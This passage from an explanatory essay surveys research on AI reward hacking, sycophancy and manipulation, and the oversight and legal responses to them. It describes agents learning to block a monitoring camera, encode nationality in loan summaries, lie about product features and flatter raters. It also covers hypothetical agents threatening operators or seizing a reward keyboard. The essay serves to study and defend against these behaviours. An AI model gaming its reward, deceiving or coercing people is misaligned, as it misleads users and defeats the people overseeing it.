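In a further run, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it to stop in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the proper behaviour, so MONA can remove the trick as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

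A planned test with two bidders in a series of auctions could not show whether MONA prevents collusion. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to collude, but the bidders never did so consistently.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA depends on the overseer judging each step without seeing how it turned out. The strictest overseer would approve a step only if it would help them finish the job themselves. The experiments used a looser rule, where the overseer predicts how useful a step will be if the agent carries on. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice that a loan summary secretly revealed nationality and correctly bet on a high score, which would lead the overseer to reward the summary without knowing about the hidden information.

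In the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on outcomes. They gave each summary to a separate, unchanging copy of the model and used the result of its decision as the approval. The hack returned because the agent learned which tone led the copy to make the profitable decision. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and rewards each step accordingly is using ordinary reinforcement learning.

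Outcomes can also shape an AI system's behaviour again through selection between finished models, the effect that Krueger and colleagues studied. This can happen if a company trains every version of its assistant with MONA but keeps whichever version brings customers back most often.

### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent can learn a long plan only if its steps look useful to its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have rated it poorly. Similarly, an assistant booking a hotel room might do better by waiting until early evening, when hotels release cancelled rooms, but under MONA it would learn to wait only if the overseer could see why waiting might help.

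How much reward an agent loses under MONA depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the overseer has perfect foresight. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do after each step, the agent gets at least as much reward as that expert. A lower-scoring agent can also be the better one. In the loan test, the missing reward was the profit from discrimination, and in the programming test, the lower-scoring model wrote better code.

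Agents seem to lose more ability when the approval used to train them is learned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast between MONA and ordinary training on the grid, then replaced the ideal approval with learned versions. In small pilot runs, the agents did not hack the reward but performed much worse at the task. The study did not use a larger model, so the evidence from language models still comes mainly from Gemini 1.5 Flash and two-step tasks. It is unclear how much ability a coding agent that works for a whole day would lose.

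Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' reward hacking. They also don't guarantee that MONA will prevent multi-step schemes. A model might have learned to scheme from other training, or a step that earns immediate reward might happen to set up a later hack.

### The agent in the sealed room

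In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter describe a sealed-room agent designed not to seize power in the outside world. The agent prints text on a screen, and an operator in the same room types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode and gives the agent 0 for every remaining step. The episode's rewards are therefore final before the operator leaves, and the agent does not count rewards from the next episode, so it has nothing to gain from a plan that unfolds outside the room.

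However, the agent has to learn that this is true. Like the booking assistant with its ratings database, it might instead suspect that its reward depends on the number in the computer's memory, which an operator could unwittingly cause someone to change after leaving the room. Cohen and colleagues therefore favour explanations that need little memory to simulate events during an episode, since simulating a room should take less memory than simulating the room and the world around it. Each extra memory cell multiplies an explanation's starting weight by a number β below 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand.

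They prove that, if simulating the outside world does take more memory, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless explanations approaches 1 as β approaches zero. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) argues informally that the agent would learn early on, from episodes led by a human mentor, that opening the door stops the reward. It also acknowledges that the design is impractical, because the agent would have to compare an enormous range of models of the world.

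People outside the room are better protected than the operator, but not fully, because the agent has a reason to give the operator a convincing answer whether or not it is correct. A doctor who leaves the room with a persuasive but wrong treatment could harm many patients. Cohen and colleagues do not consider deception of the operator dangerous, because people can discover the error and adjust the procedure. For example, a team could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against a proposal. This prevents harm only if they discover the error before someone acts on it.

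The door protects the operator because the agent loses reward if the operator leaves. But this also gives the agent a reason to keep the operator inside. If honest work earns 0.7 a step and a successful threat earns 1.0, as in the earlier example, a threat that needs no preparation has a higher expected reward than honest work when the chance that the operator leaves is below 30 per cent. The agent cannot lock the door and controls nothing outside, so any threat would be a bluff, but a frightened operator might believe it. The agent never plans beyond the current episode, but it remembers earlier ones, including which appeals worked.

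### Why a single answer can still flatter

These designs remove the reward an agent would gain by changing a person, a scoring system or a later situation. None can remove the link between an answer and its rating, because the agent learns its task through that link.

In the earlier example, a customer wrongly thinks that a passport with one month left is good enough, and raters score agreement at 1 and correction at 0.5. Judging plans by the current reward function changes nothing, because that function already prefers agreement. Under decoupled approval, a rater has to read the queried answer to rate it, so its flattery works on the rater even if the assistant never sends it. A path-specific objective that holds the customer's opinion steady preserves the false belief that makes agreement welcome. MONA makes no difference to standard RLHF, where each episode is already one prompt and one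 answer. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot solve sycophancy.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for an overseer to judge accurately, and combining MONA with methods that help overseers judge better. Smaller steps won't help in the passport example, because a single sentence can mislead. *RLHS* proposes showing people a simulated outcome before they rate an answer, which in this case might be a refusal at the border. Farquhar and colleagues object that such feedback lets outcomes back into the reward, as in the loan test where the hack returned. The objection matters less for a single answer about visas, which has no later step to exploit, than for an assistant that deals with the same customer for months. Outcome-based ratings could again reward that assistant for gradually making the customer easier to please.

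## Limiting harm while human feedback stays in use

Flattery can still raise the rating of a single answer under every training design described so far. A company that keeps using human feedback can collect it at a better moment, use other models for some of the judging, limit how far it trains the model towards a high score, and test the finished model for manipulation. Legislators can add penalties for harm that these measures don't prevent.

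### Rating advice after its results are known

A customer may give the booking assistant five stars for saying that a hotel is beside the beach, then arrive and find a motorway between the two. *RLHS*, by Liang and colleagues, argues that someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation is predicting how it will turn out, and that the advice influences the prediction. Training on such ratings therefore rewards an assistant for making people too optimistic.

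The proposed remedy shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before the evaluator compares conversations. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and makes a choice, and a second model then simulates what follows. The simulation may be inaccurate, but it uses the facts about the product and ignores what the assistant said about it, so the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by lying.

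Liang and colleagues tested this mainly on shopping advice. The assistant knew the features and prices of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked something the customer needed. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, and buying nothing scored 0. After training on immediate ratings, a small Llama 2 model had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average purchase score of −0.71. When one customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, a model trained this way falsely said that two of the three had it. Training with simulated outcomes lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the purchase score to 0.18.

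The researchers then gave 200 people similar shopping tasks with newer models trained by each method. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
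| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returned products | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared only the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

People judged the finished models, but a language model supplied the feedback used in training. Shopping also suits training with simulated outcomes unusually well, because product features are matters of fact, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Outside shopping, the method reduced sycophancy only slightly. On a general test of how far answers shift with a user's stated preferences, the score was 0.667 after training with simulated outcomes, 0.700 after ordinary training and 0.685 before either.

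The outcome also has to extend far enough into the future. If the evaluator sees N steps of it, the estimated difference in value between two policies can be wrong by up to

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose each step is a month, rewards range from 0 to 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a policy can be worth at most 10. The error can reach 4.8 with six months of outcomes and 0.7 with two years. Even tracking outcomes for a very long time would not expose an assistant that had changed the customer's tastes, since someone who now prefers package tours will still be content with them two years later.

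### Asking real people again

Instead of simulating outcomes, a system can ask people to reconsider their ratings later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that does this. It prompts the user for a rating after a chatbot conversation. When it detects a related event, such as an emailed booking confirmation, it asks whether they would still give the same rating. Eight people used it for two weeks, and 71 of the 182 recorded conversations led to a second rating. Most changes in trust were decreases, which participants attributed to checking other sources or looking again at their options.

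Eight people are too few to show how common this is, and a confirmation email doesn't prove that the chatbot's advice led to the booking. The method also reduces privacy, because the extension has to monitor browsing and email to time its questions. It keeps the browsing record on the user's computer unless the user agrees to share it.

Nobody trained a model on these second ratings. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, recommends optional follow-ups days or weeks later. Researchers would first use them to evaluate models, and train on them only after validating them. That order seems right, because an assistant rewarded for delayed ratings could also game them, for example by discouraging disappointed customers from replying.

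### Moving the judgement to an AI

Shapira and colleagues think their analysis of sycophancy supports replacing some human feedback with explicit rules or AI judges, which need not inherit raters' biases. An agent also has much less reason to coerce an AI judge working from written principles, because the judge has no job or private life to threaten. But the agent now gains from whatever the judge overrates. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests AI judges for such weaknesses, including a preference for answers that sound confident, contain citations, or agree with or flatter the user whether or not they are correct. A judge can therefore reward flattery aimed at someone else. During training, agents also find gaps that a judge's instructions seem to cover. The vetoed booking model, for example, stopped lying and began to talk customers out of their trips.

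The written principles can themselves encourage agreement, including principles that few developers would consider risky, such as "be empathetic". In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, among them empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with rubrics that stressed these values and, for comparison, with rubrics that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, stressing the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement, where the user needed correction or at least a qualification. The effect is modest given that the values were picked to produce it, and randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions.

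The same study suggests that human feedback is less biased than its critics often assume. In three public collections of human comparisons, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this margin came from cases where the user was right. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The collections differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but developers may be able to keep human raters and reduce the bias by changing who they recruit and what they ask.

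Neither kind of judge deals with everything that happens after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also placed a matching profile of the user directly before a question, much as a chatbot's memory might. Across 14 models, this raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. A model can't learn to resist such profiles from a judge's feedback if the judge is never given them during training.

### What a KL penalty guarantees

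A KL penalty penalises behaviour that the reference model would rarely produce, however people judge the answer. An agent that always does something the reference model does with probability q has a divergence of at least ln(1/q). If the reference model flatters in one answer out of five, constant flattery gives a divergence of at least 1.6. If it threatens people once in a million conversations, constant threats give at least 13.8, and if it never threatens anyone, the divergence is infinite. The penalty therefore protects much better against coercion than against sycophancy.

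Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prefer this penalty to some alternatives. Developers could instead limit total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes. But then only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even when the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. If manipulation earns the highest reward, this limit makes manipulation more likely.

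The guarantee has a gap, though, because the reference model only imitates people, and an agent can stay close to a good imitation while being very far from the people it imitates. Suppose a travel company's human staff would never threaten a customer. Their transcripts can't establish this with certainty, so a model trained on them might give a threat a probability of one in a thousand in an unfamiliar situation. An agent that always threatens customers in that situation would have a divergence of 6.9 from the model but an infinite divergence from the real staff.

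Cohen and colleagues show that even an ideal imitator has this problem. In their proof, one hypothesis is that the staff behave normally until some simple event that has never happened, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. This fits the transcripts exactly as well as the hypothesis that the staff will carry on as before. The imitator can give it less weight only because it is more complicated, and each extra bit needed to describe it halves its weight. If it takes 20 more bits, it keeps about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary hypothesis. Once the event occurs, an agent can adopt this behaviour for a total penalty of no more than about 13.9 nats, however decent the staff are.

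More transcripts help only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened. The researchers prove that this is extraordinarily slow, and they compare it to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

### A teacher who learned to say nothing

In their experiment with a real language model, Mixtral, an agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, which limited how far it could diverge from Mixtral's own behaviour.

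With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to stay silent. If neither side wrote anything, the student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which was safer than risking an unhappy remark. Staying silent used the budget mostly at the start. After a few blank lines Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none of it. With a budget of 10, the teacher was silent less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts in pairs, it chose the untrained teacher over the budget-10 version 85 per cent of the time and over the budget-20 version 89 per cent of the time.

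A budget of 10 corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and the researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student saying things like "I didn't want to bother you". Lengthening the conversation without increasing the budget didn't make silence rarer, although the average divergence per word fell. The researchers advise developers to track the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per word.

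Silence is a mild harm, and the student was a language model. The theorem also concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and the experiment didn't test the claim that the highest-scoring strategies are usually simple. The experiment does show an agent using up its whole allowance on one change in behaviour, which the penalty then hardly discourages.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

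Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a cautious one. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person gives, and it asks that person for help with the remaining probability. If three plausible models put the probability of making a threat at 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and zero, the cautious imitator uses zero. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, an agent diverges no more from the real person than from this imitator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

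The idea comes from earlier work on agents that are unsure how the world works. In Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, the agent ranks its explanations of the world by probability and keeps the likeliest ones until together they cover more than a share β of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

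Here ν is an explanation, M^β is the set the agent has kept, and V is the expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the booking assistant is 70 per cent confident that its reward is whatever number someone types in, and 30 per cent confident that it is the operator's real satisfaction. Honest work is worth 0.7 under either explanation. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1.0 under the first and 0.1 under the second. An ordinary agent averages these to 0.73 and seizes the keyboard. An agent with β at 0.95 has to consider both explanations, so it values seizing the keyboard at the lower figure, 0.1, and works honestly. With β at 0.6, it would consider only the likelier explanation and seize the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter present the keyboard argument as informal and still in need of proof.

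A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, such as a person, who can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent randomly draws one explanation of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. It lets the mentor act if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero. When plausible explanations disagree about the agent's best plan, its worst-case reward is low, so it defers more often. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that it asks for help less and less.

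The safety proof relies on a pessimistic model of the world for every event that has never happened. In this model, everything works as it really does until the event, after which reward is zero forever. No observation so far can contradict it. If β is high enough for the agent to keep this model, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. Because nobody has to specify the event in advance, this is a possible answer to the broken vase problem, where a designer can't list every kind of damage to penalise.

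The required caution can be extreme. The probability that the agent ever causes the event without the mentor is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the agent's initial belief in the true explanation and c_E is the initial belief in the gloomy version as a fraction of that. If w(μ) is 1 per cent and c_E is one thousandth, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires β to be at least 0.9999999. A long period of watching the mentor first would raise the agent's belief in the truth and make this less severe. The method is also far too expensive to compute except with very simple sets of explanations.

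Pessimism of this kind discourages an agent from making a threat, forging a score or locking a door for the first time. It offers no such guarantee against flattery, selective omission or a misleadingly cheerful tone, because these already have many precedents.

### How often a model manipulates, and how well it works

No training method rules out manipulation, so developers also try to measure it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy, personal finance and health.

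Participants stated a view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how to divide an investment between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked with the model for at least five turns. In one version the model had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. In another it had the hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. Participants then gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their study payment. The petitions, funds and food supplements were invented, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

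A language model checked the tested model's replies on public policy for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate people, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden goal.

This large difference in frequency mostly did not lead to a difference in effect. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more views and won more commitments to sign a petition than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In finance, both again outperformed the cards, and instructions to manipulate helped only with strengthening views that people already held. In health, the model without those instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening views. Some tactics may have backfired, since participants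 were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so when it had disparaged other people or raised doubts about their surroundings. These are exploratory correlations, so the tactics may not have caused the difference.

A release test that counted only manipulative replies could therefore rank two models in the wrong order. If one model manipulates in 30 of 100 conversations and succeeds in a tenth of those, it changes three people's minds. A model that manipulates in only nine of 100 but succeeds in half of those changes four or five. Results from one country also may not apply in another. Of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference.

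The test is a limited measure of the dangers of human feedback. Its eight tactics do not include flattery. Researchers wrote the model's goal, so the results don't show what it might have learned from users' ratings. The measure of success also includes people whom the model persuaded honestly. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study companionship, romance or mental health, where dependence is a particular concern.

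User complaints are unlikely to fill these gaps. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people a manipulative and a neutral chatbot reply in each of 11 scenarios. Participants readily noticed when a chatbot claimed false authority or turned to sexual role-play. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or thought them normal, and a few preferred manipulative replies that they found comforting or entertaining.

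### What the tests decide

Google DeepMind used this method for the results in Gemini 3 Pro's model card and in the accompanying report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The framework sets capability levels that call for extra safeguards, and since September 2025 it has included one for harmful manipulation. That level concerns people who misuse a model to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, so a model could stay well below it and still tell millions of users that they were right in a quarrel.

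In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for users and its written specification for models. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update later that month, it promised to treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch. Everyday sycophancy and large-scale manipulation therefore fall under separate procedures, and OpenAI sets the standard for its own models in both.

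### What the law reaches

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

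The ban covers harm to "another person", so it can protect bystanders who never used the system. It can apply even if the company intended no harm. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban mention that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they succeed in gaming human feedback. But the ban covers only significant harm, which excludes much of what feedback rewards. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large one for society. They also count an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, even if it fails.

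Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies to what a system does to people, and the Act exempts research and development before a system goes on the market. A company may therefore train on thumbs-up ratings or return visits, as long as the product doesn't manipulate people in the prohibited way. Makers of general-purpose models must also document their training methods and what the model is designed to optimise for, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Regulators could learn from it that users' approval counts towards the reward, but the requirement doesn't forbid using approval this way.

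State laws on companion chatbots in the United States mostly regulate the conversation. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires such a procedure. For users known to be minors, it also requires reminders to take a break at least every three hours and measures against sexually explicit material. The California law lets people harmed by a violation sue. It would not apply to the booking assistant, because it excludes chatbots used only for customer service.

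An early version of the Californian bill went further and would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging greater engagement or giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill became law. The requirement would still have regulated the chatbot's behaviour and not its training, but a company that trained its chatbot with return visits as the reward would have found it hard to comply.
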